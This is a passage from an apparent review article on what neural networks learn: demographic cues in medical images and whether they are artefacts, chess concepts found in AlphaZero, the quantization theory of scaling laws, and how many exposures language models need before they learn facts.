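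The larger weakness was that both test sets came from the same two sources as the training data. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a June 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that the result had not yet been replicated. Later replications scored lower. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 on images like those used in training. On 252 photographs from elsewhere, their network was right 78.6% of the time, and it did worse on eyes with disease at the centre of the retina. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population and reached an AUC of only 0.80.

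The difference between men's and women's retinas still looks real. An artefact could explain the results only if it differed between men and women across several clinics, and Munk and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.90 with three-dimensional scans, a different imaging method. But the impression that a network could identify sex almost perfectly from any retina did not hold up.

The objection is stronger against some of the other predictions. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that predicts it better than chance may have learned only to estimate age. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem using retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar.

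### Recorded race from X-rays

Artefacts are harder to dismiss in the case of race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believed that race was almost impossible to tell from a scan. On three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images in total, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks trained on one collection still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on another.

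Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the cue. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which show most of the dense bone, made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of the picture worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

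These checks show that none of the tested factors explains the result by itself, but the cue still may not be anatomical. A signal that survives in an unrecognisable image might well come from how a hospital takes or processes its X-rays. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital location still worked, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with equal disease distribution. Balancing a data set often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for some of the fall.

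Later studies examined how the images were made. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) identified visual attributes linked to the predictions, including how clearly the skeleton showed and where the collarbones lay. Its expert panel suspected that differences between portable bedside machines and standard ones explained these attributes, but the collarbone result was the opposite of what this explanation implied. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) argues that X-ray settings do affect the predictions. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of scans in words, concludes that such predictions are "largely driven by non-biological confounders". Its evidence comes from a fairly small network trained on 15,000 X-rays, so "largely" is probably too strong a claim to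 make about every network and hospital.

The most direct test of the artefact objection used ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on data from one hospital system and tested them on data from another. At the second, the AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then unbalanced the training data. In one version, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women, so a network could often get race right by detecting sex. As they varied the imbalance in sex or age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The reverse manipulation barely changed the AUC for sex, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

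For heart ultrasound, this is strong evidence that the networks detected sex but mostly inferred race from other things. It doesn't settle the question for X-rays, where the scores were far higher and the known confounders explained much less. The X-ray networks clearly found a pattern that radiologists miss, but nobody has shown that it comes from patients' bodies. This matters because a pattern that comes from a hospital's equipment may disappear when the hospital replaces that equipment.

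Networks can also learn these distinctions when their labels concern something else. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, networks built for diagnosis can accurately predict patients' race, sex and age. As with any probe, finding this information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. That claim goes beyond their experiments, which measured how well networks recognise race, not how they diagnose disease.

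### Chess concepts from self-play

Chess avoids the problems that cameras and hospitals introduce, because the board contains everything relevant. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by training only on the moves and results of games it played against itself. No positions were labelled as having an exposed king or a pinned piece.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network for a broad range of human chess concepts. By testing different layers at different points in training, they mapped when and where each concept became readable, and found that AlphaZero acquires human chess knowledge as it trains. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, assessed how its opening play developed.

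The result could still be an artefact of the probe, which may itself compute a simple concept such as the difference in material. Comparing checkpoints helps, because if a probe does much better late in training than early on, with the same positions and the same kind of classifier, the improvement must come from changes in the network.

Such probes can find only concepts that people have already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for unnamed concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers used its training history to select complex positions and looked for concepts in its internal activity without specifying any beforehand. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from examples and if it was new, which they judged by breaking down and comparing the patterns in AlphaZero's games and human games.

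Requiring that concepts be teachable to another agent helps filter out noise, since an agent would learn little from examples that had nothing in common. It is less effective at filtering out habits peculiar to AlphaZero, because a second program might learn those just as easily. The researchers therefore also gave example positions to four of the world's top grandmasters to see whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

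Some of the difficulty may arise because AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming that both sides play perfectly, whereas a human player has to beat an opponent who makes mistakes. A concept can therefore be correct and still feel unnatural to a grandmaster. The selection also favours teachable concepts, and four players are too few to show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could ever understand.

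## Why does training at larger scale add rarer concepts?

Developers can predict quite well how far a language model's loss will fall when they give it more parameters or more text, but they can't tell from the loss what the larger model has learned that the smaller one hasn't. One influential explanation is that the smaller model has already learned the facts and skills that help predict many tokens, and that extra scale lets the larger model also learn rarer ones, which each help on fewer tokens.

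### Scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI fitted simple formulas to the falling loss of language models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the fits in 2022, when they trained a model called Chinchilla, and their formula is still a common reference point:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor set by the unpredictability of text, and A and B are constants. The loss above the floor, called the reducible loss, is the sum of two power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given number always changes its term by the same proportion. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the parameter term to 46% of its previous size.

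This curve is smooth, yet some abilities seem to be absent in small models and present in larger ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for many sudden gains to add up to a smooth curve.

### A long list of skills

Michaud and colleagues conjecture that predicting text breaks down into a very large number of separate facts and skills. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete chunks. One quantum might be the capital of Mongolia, and another the procedure for adding two numbers. In their theory, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.

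Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and the theory assumes that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. In the simplest version, every quantum saves the same number of bits whenever it applies, so the most useful quanta are the most frequent. If we number them in that order, the fraction of predictions that need the *k*-th quantum is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the fractions add up to 1. The exponent α determines how quickly the quanta get rarer. When α is smaller, the rare quanta make up more of the total.

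In a long English text, the hundredth most common word appears very roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. This pattern, called Zipf's law, makes a similar power law for skills plausible, though skills may be distributed differently from words and nobody has a list of skills to count. The linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues tend to learn rare patterns late, which gives some support to the assumption that networks learn common skills before rare ones.

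### From the list to the scaling law

Suppose that every prediction needs exactly one quantum. The average loss is *a* on predictions whose quantum the network has learned and a higher value, *b*, on the others. For a network that has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

The sum in brackets is the fraction of predictions that still need something the network lacks. When *n* is large, the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from *n* onwards closely approximates the sum of its terms, and that area is n^−α/α. Therefore

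L(n) ≈ L∞ + C n^−α

where L∞ = a is the floor and C = (b − a)/(α ζ(α+1)) is a constant. Each new quantum removes a small step of loss, but there are so many of them that the total looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues connect this to network size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times the parameters can then hold ten times as many quanta, so the reducible loss falls in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of parameters.

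For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number of examples that use it, which they call τ. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of the *k*-th quantum. The last one that the network learns is the one for which D × p_n = τ, and solving for *n* gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

Substituting this into the loss formula gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because quanta further down the list are rarer, so ten times as much text teaches the model fewer than ten times as many quanta. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

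Quanta can save different numbers of bits. In one variant, a network that lacks a quantum guesses tokens by their overall frequency, so rarer quanta save more bits each time they apply. Michaud and colleagues show that the loss then has an extra logarithmic term but is still close to a power law when *n* is large.

### What ten times further down the list costs

The Chinchilla parameter exponent suggests that α is 0.34. The table shows the theory's predictions with this value for networks that get further down the list than a starting network.

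| Quanta learned | Reducible loss left | Parameters needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 46% | 10× | 22× |
| 100× | 21% | 100× | about 480× |
| 1,000× | 10% | 1,000× | about 10,500× |

The 22 in the second row is 10^1.34. A quantum ten times further down the list is rarer by the same factor, so the data requirement grows just enough to offset the lower frequency.

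Suppose the starting network has learned 1,000 quanta. According to the formula, these cover about 92% of all predictions, and the thousandth is useful about once in 37,000 tokens. If the network goes on to learn 10,000 quanta, the 9,000 new ones matter for only about 4% of predictions, and the last of them is useful about once in 800,000 tokens.

A quantum's place on the list depends on both the skill and the training text. The canary's song may be far down the list for general web pages but near the top for books about cage birds. Developers can therefore make a rare skill learnable by adding text that uses it, without making the network larger. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training text. This would be useful if anyone could make the estimate. Counting mentions of canaries is easy,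 but counting the sentences in which a piece of tacit laboratory knowledge would have improved the next-word prediction is much harder.

### Five hundred lamps

To test whether the mechanism works, Michaud and colleagues built a task whose skills they knew in advance. It extends the staircase lamp's parity problem to 500 lamps, each controlled by its own secret set of three switches out of 100. An input gives the positions of all the switches and indicates one lamp, and the network has to work out whether that lamp is on. Because each set has only three switches, there are 161,700 possible sets for each lamp, few enough for gradient descent to find the right one.

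The experimenters made some lamps appear much more often than others, using the theory's power law with α = 0.4. The most common lamp accounted for about 35% of the examples, the hundredth most common for about one in 1,800, and the rarest for about one in 17,000. Each training step used 20,000 examples, so the network saw the rarest lamp about once per step.

The networks were small, with a single hidden layer. On each lamp, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all lamps fell smoothly. The same happened across networks of different sizes and across training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. Each lamp had a rough scale below which networks failed on it and above which they succeeded. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the random starting weights influence which lamps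 a small network learns.

According to the theory, a lamp that came up a tenth as often should have taken ten times as many steps to solve, but it took only about 6.5 times as many. The theory predicts that the number of solved lamps grows by a factor of about 27 between step 1,000 and step 100,000, while the measured relation implies a factor of nearly 60, if the network doesn't run out of lamps first. So the loss fell faster with training than the theory predicts, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

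The experiment shows that a smooth power law can arise from sudden gains, but it provides little evidence about whether language works this way. The lamps are all-or-nothing by construction, since a network that has found two of a lamp's three switches still does no better than chance. Some concepts are useful even when partly learned. For example, a person who half understands the offside rule can get many decisions right.

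### The loss on single tokens

To study real language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. They recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers.

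Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models achieved them on more tokens, which fits the idea that models work down a list of quanta as they grow. But the other losses were spread over a wide range, and the tokens that contributed most to the average had losses of around 5 to 10 bits. If every prediction needed one quantum, and every quantum saved the same number of bits, the losses would instead have formed two separate groups, one for tokens whose quantum the model had learned and one for the rest.

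The researchers also followed individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly between one size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe these patterns with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on a single quantum, much as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, while a polygenic token depends on many. For example, a model finishing the sentence "The yellow bird that the miners took underground was a ..." may use grammar, the colours of birds and some mining history, each of which makes "canary" a little more probable.

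Scores on a whole test should also rise gradually with scale if the quanta it requires are spread along the list, and jump if those quanta lie close together. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later research by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This supports the claim that smooth averages can conceal sudden gains, though it doesn't show that all gains are sudden.

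### Sorting predictions by the skill behind them

Michaud and colleagues then tried to identify individual quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated how every weight in the network should change to lower the loss on that token. They grouped tokens with similar weight changes, reasoning that changing the same weights should improve predictions that rely on the same part of the network.

Many of the 400 groups made sense. One contained numbers that continued a counting sequence, and another contained line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. Most groups involved predicting the same token every time, but the predictions in a group usually shared a reason as well. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one group consisted of commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

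Because the method takes a lot of compute, the researchers applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, and only to tokens the model already predicted confidently and correctly. The groups therefore show what common skills look like but provide no direct evidence about the rare ones that a larger model would add.

The sizes of the groups provide a rough test of the assumed power law. Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that group sizes should fall with a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 and count this as agreement, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the test is too imprecise to provide much evidence. When they tried the method on the lamps, where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1, an error of 0.3. The measured slope is also compatible with the −1.34 implied by the Chinchilla exponent. The two implied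 slopes differ because the Chinchilla formula subtracts a floor from the loss before fitting the exponent, while the Pythia fit used the whole loss.

### Smooth tokens and mismatched exponents

Loss on most tokens falls gradually with scale. Michaud and colleagues argue that many quanta, each learned discretely, would together produce this gradual curve. But they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and concede that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation. A sharp drop in loss on one token isn't decisive either, because with a single training run per model size it could be noise.

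The theory is hard to refute because a defender can explain a sudden drop in a token's loss by saying that the token needs one quantum, and a gradual drop by saying that it needs many. A proper test would have to count the quanta behind a prediction without looking at its loss curve, and the grouping method is much too crude for that.

The predicted relation between the exponents looks like a better test of the theory. With a parameter exponent α of 0.34, the data exponent should be α/(1+α), or about 0.25, which is reasonably close to Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.28. But a team at the research institute Epoch AI refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got a data exponent of 0.37 and a parameter exponent of about 0.35. The theory doesn't allow the data exponent to be the larger of the two, because α/(1+α) is always smaller than α. A data exponent of 0.37 would require an α of about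 0.59.

That is a failure of the formula, but a weaker objection to the idea behind it. In the lamp experiment, where the skills were discrete and followed a known power law, the exponent for training steps was also larger than α (0.45 against 0.4). The relation can therefore fail even when its main assumptions hold. For the same reason, the near match with the original 0.28 was never strong support. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to settle the question.

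Larger networks learn more from the same text, so developers can make up for a shortage of data, up to a point, by using a larger network. The theory in its original form doesn't include this trade-off. In the theory, extra parameters only provide more room and don't change the number of examples needed to learn a quantum, so whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, sets the limit.

Michaud returned to the theory in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, draw on it for a formula in which parameters and data limit the number of quanta jointly:

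n = 1 / (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))

U is the number of different tokens in the training set, no matter how often the network rereads them. The formula allows a trade-off between parameters and data. If the two limit a network equally and α is 0.34, doubling the parameters lets the network learn the same number of quanta from about 42% less text.

The joint formula also predicts that extra text helps large networks more than small ones. If the number of quanta sets the loss, a small network that already holds as many quanta as it can should gain little from more text, while a large one should gain more. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for network size and amount of text, so it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million different tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in both. Xu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on four amounts of text and found that larger networks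 did gain more.

Their quanta formula has one fewer adjustable number than the Chinchilla formula but fitted the 20 results more closely, with a typical error of 0.013 against 0.027. When they fitted both formulas to the results for the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses for the largest, the error was 0.015 for the quanta formula and 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. An extended formula, with an extra setting for how sharply the limiting factor changes from parameters to data, reduced the error on the same prediction to 0.006.

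This is the best quantitative evidence for the theory so far, but it comes from networks with at most 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on texts of at most 400 million tokens. Most large-scale pretraining doesn't repeat text this way. Other theories in which parameters and data interact might fit as well. The extended formula also implies an α of about 0.14, less than half the value from Chinchilla. At that value, a quantum ten times further down the list would be about 14 times as rare, instead of 22 times. The estimates of α currently disagree too much to be used to calculate how much text a particular rare skill needs.

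The joint formula also doesn't explain why a larger network would need fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues found shorter plateaus in larger attention models, which suggests one possible reason. If full-sized models behave the same way, scale could add rare concepts both by giving the network room for them and by letting it learn more from each example.

The theory also treats quanta as independent, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for leaving the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. It therefore applies much more to rare concepts than to composite ones. Researchers still build on it, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to suggest why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation might also gain more from each increase in scale.

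### Refining a smooth approximation

Sharma and Kaplan, and later Bahri and colleagues, offer a rival account that treats a network as an approximation to a smooth function, without assuming a list of skills. A larger network approximates the same function more closely everywhere.

Approximating a curve with straight lines shows how this gives a power law. Someone could draw how the average temperature changes over a year using four straight segments. If they used eight, each would cover half as much of the year. The gap between the line and the curve grows with the square of a segment's length, so it would shrink to about a quarter, and the squared error to about a sixteenth.

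Text varies in far more ways than the date does. If inputs vary in *d* independent directions, and the network divides that space into a number of regions proportional to N, the width of each region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The squared error grows with the fourth power of the width, so

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 corresponds to about 12 directions. In a space with that many directions, ten times as many parameters make each region only about 18% narrower, so progress is slow. Michaud and colleagues note that Bahri and colleagues extended this kind of argument from parameters to data.

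In this account, scale mainly refines the distinctions a network draws. Each increase in size makes the boundary between canaries and goldfinches a little more accurate, so the network misclassifies fewer birds. This fits the many tokens whose loss falls gradually, but it is a less natural explanation for isolated facts, because you can't get a good approximation to the capital of Mongolia from the capitals of neighbouring countries.

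The two accounts could therefore both be right about different kinds of concept. Brill tried to combine them in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. In one regime, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts like a quantum that the network has to learn separately. In the other, one huge cluster dominates, and the network improves by approximating a function across it more finely. Brill tested the theory only on toy data, so it is still unknown which regime, or what mixture of the two, describes language.

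Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, try to predict the data exponent from the text's statistics alone. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. The intuition is that a larger training set makes it possible to distinguish weaker correlations from chance, so a model can learn to use clues from further back. They report that their predictions closely match the results for two kinds of small language model, each trained on two collections of text. If they are right, more data helps partly by letting a model use weaker and more distant clues, which are better described as subtle than as rare.

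### Exponents that reveal nothing about the text

All of these accounts trace the power law to some property of the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that this is mostly a mistake for current language models, and that the exponents come from how the networks work and would be much the same for a wide range of texts.

One proposed explanation for the training-time exponent is the softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the network becomes more confident in its predictions, its updates get weaker, and the part of the loss that comes from incomplete training falls roughly as the inverse cube root of training time. In ordinary pretraining, where each token is new, more training time also means more data, so the data exponent should also be about one third.

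Larger networks have lower loss for separate reasons. A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width. Another part is inversely proportional to its depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. If developers increase width and depth in proportion, the number of parameters grows with the cube of the width, so the exponent relating loss to parameters is also one third.

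Liu and Gore show that these values fit loss data from three families of models well. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. Both Chinchilla data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, are also near one third, whereas under the quantization model a parameter exponent of one third implies a data exponent of one quarter. There is less evidence on width and depth, and Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. They also accept that, early in training, exponents may depend on the data. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derive from language, between 0.14 and 0.19 by Liu and Gore's account, are consistent with that early stage.

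If this view is correct, networks could still learn common facts before rare ones, since training provides more examples of common facts. But the exponent would no longer be evidence of how many rare skills there are or how rare they get, because the frequencies would mainly change the constants in the formula. Predicting when a model will learn a particular rare fact would require measuring how many times a network needs to see such a fact and how often the training text contains it.

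## How often must a model see something before it knows it?

The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact depends on the model's size, how varied the mentions are, and what else is in the training text. A model can learn some facts from a hundred mentions and fail to learn others from three thousand.

### Counting mentions

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the amount of relevant text in its training data. For a question such as which city Dante was born in, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognises the names of people, places and things. The count is rough, because a page can mention both without saying where Dante was born. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33%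 of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

The counts still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was also over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

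Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people given the relevant Wikipedia page did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model already did badly on them. This is good evidence that training on the relevant documents causes the higher accuracy.

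The researchers then estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. In the BLOOM family, accuracy on these questions rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, matching humans would take more than 10^18 parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15. On either figure, scaling alone looked hopeless as a way to learn rare facts.

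### How the extrapolation has aged

Newer models know many more rare facts than that line would suggest, at least if the facts are in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They showed each model an article's text up to just before the fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it. They then asked about the fact without that text, using two wordings in each direction, such as where a band played its first gig and which band played its first gig there. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model passed all four questions.

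GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, a fact's rarity had little effect on encoding but a large effect on recall. "Thinking" here means the model produces intermediate text before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-read fifth of articles | Facts from the most-read fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
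| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | about 83% | about 96% |

The encoding test may be generous, since the preceding text can help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Page views are also only a proxy for how often a fact appears in training text. Even so, these models do well on fairly obscure facts with far fewer than 10^18 parameters. Their developers don't publish the sizes, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from how many obscure questions they can answer. Its highest estimate, for GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 5 trillion parameters, with a range that extends to 17 trillion, which is still more than 50,000 times smaller than 10^18.

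The line was too pessimistic for at least two reasons. First, Kandpal and colleagues tested models that answered immediately, so a fact that a model had stored but could not retrieve counted as missing. Second, accuracy on facts of a given rarity probably follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, as Li describes. A straight line through the slow start of such a curve greatly overestimates the model size needed to reach the top.

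The basic finding has held up better. Li asked 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. At the most obscure level, which includes computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, the best models answered 22% to 28% of questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Scores at this level are low partly because Li used the failures of six reference models to decide which questions belong there. But thinking helped with moderately obscure facts and gave no benefit at this level, as one would expect if the models lacked most of these facts rather than had trouble retrieving them.

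Newer training methods don't seem to let a model of a given size store many more facts. On some standard benchmarks, small recent models match much larger old ones. If recall of obscure facts had improved as quickly, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. His upper bound is about 4 points a year, so a modest improvement remains possible.

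*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined when models learn, using eight "point-in-time" models with the same design, each trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024. For 16,239 test questions, the researchers measured how much the probability these models assigned to the question and its correct answer varied from year to year. Large variation suggests that web text covers the topic less consistently. They then tracked six other models' accuracy on these questions during training.

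Early in training, the models did about equally well on the variable and stable questions. By the end, they did better on the variable ones in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test. The average gap was 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The gap shrank to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and to 1.4 with further adjustments.

This fits the idea that models learn inconsistently covered knowledge later, but it doesn't test Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation, because variability is different from frequency. If the variable questions were simply about rarer facts, models would probably have ended up worse at them, but they ended up better.

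### Two bits per parameter

Nobody knows how much information real text contains, so it is hard to measure how much a model has learned from it in total. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and sex. Specifying one of 200 birthplaces takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and specifying all six attributes takes about 47.6 bits. They trained networks on short biographies of up to 20 million of these people and calculated from the loss how many bits each network had stored.

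Networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

An exposure in this experiment is an encounter with the fact, usually in new wording. The variety matters, since in earlier work by the same researchers, networks trained on only one wording of each person's biography could memorise it but could answer almost no questions about it.

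These figures describe networks that are at capacity. A network with spare capacity needs fewer exposures. By these figures, doubling the parameters would let a network store the same facts after a tenth as many exposures. The original quantization model leaves out this kind of trade-off between size and data.

How well a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of its training text. When only one token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest from junk, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell sharply, especially when exposures were few. The last column of the table combines the reductions in capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li report with the 1 bit per parameter they measured at 100 exposures.

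| Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter, useful text only | Bits per parameter, one part useful to seven parts junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 | about 0.05 |
| 300 | not given | about 0.33 |
| 600 | not given | about 0.67 |
| 1,000 | about 2 | about 0.77 |

Putting a marker such as a website's name before every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. A network can presumably learn from the marker which passages contain facts that will come up again.

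How much a network can store seems to depend on all of its parameters, including those it rarely uses. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, an ordinary network stored only about 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Li likewise found that in real mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted knowledge of obscure facts better than the number of parameters used for each token.

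### When a model skips a whole subject

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar invented biographies into ordinary web text. A network with 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing about them when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. In a larger network with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy jumped from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

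More training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller network until it had seen each one about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of them. Yet by Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, a network of that size could store all 320,000.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for space. Suppose a network can store M bits, and its loss on web text follows a power law:

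web loss = C + A/M^α

Using one more bit of capacity for web text lowers that loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Using the bit for a fact saves one bit every time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency, f. A network that minimises its total loss therefore stores the fact only if, approximately,

f > αA/M^(α+1)

This formula includes only a fact's share of the text, which stays the same when longer training gives the network more exposures to the fact. The invented people all appeared equally often, so the network learned either most of the biographies or almost none. Facts in a real text collection vary in frequency, so they cross the threshold at different times, which would hide the jump.

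The formula also predicts how the threshold falls as models grow, with the same exponent that the quantization model gives for the rarest skill a network can hold. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so ten times as many parameters should let a network learn facts that are about 19 times rarer. When they measured the threshold directly, using biographies of varying frequency, the factor was about 14. They found a similar power law in three families of real models for questions about Wikipedia topics, again using page views to approximate frequency, though its steepness differed between families.

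The theory assumes that the network makes the best use of its capacity, which real training may not achieve. The biographies in most of the experiments also took up a much larger share of the text than any single subject does in practice. Still, the same kind of jump appeared when the rare material involved calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts.

If the theory is right, throwing away some of the rare data can help, because the model then sees what remains more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with a 410-million-parameter network that had learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When they kept a random 56% of the biographies, the network reached nearly 40% accuracy. When they kept 62.5%, each person again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell back to near zero. In another test, they added very short versions of real Wikipedia biographies,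 which fit more mentions into the same amount of text, and the number of facts learned rose 20-fold.

If a small model has learned nothing about a subject, a model ten times its size, trained on the same text, may still learn something about it. This is a problem for anyone who uses small models to predict what large ones will learn.

### The wait before recall

Even a network trained only on biographies doesn't start learning individual facts straight away. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a small network through such training. It quickly learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the lowest level possible without knowledge of any individual. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number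 of people, so it lasted longer when each person appeared less often.

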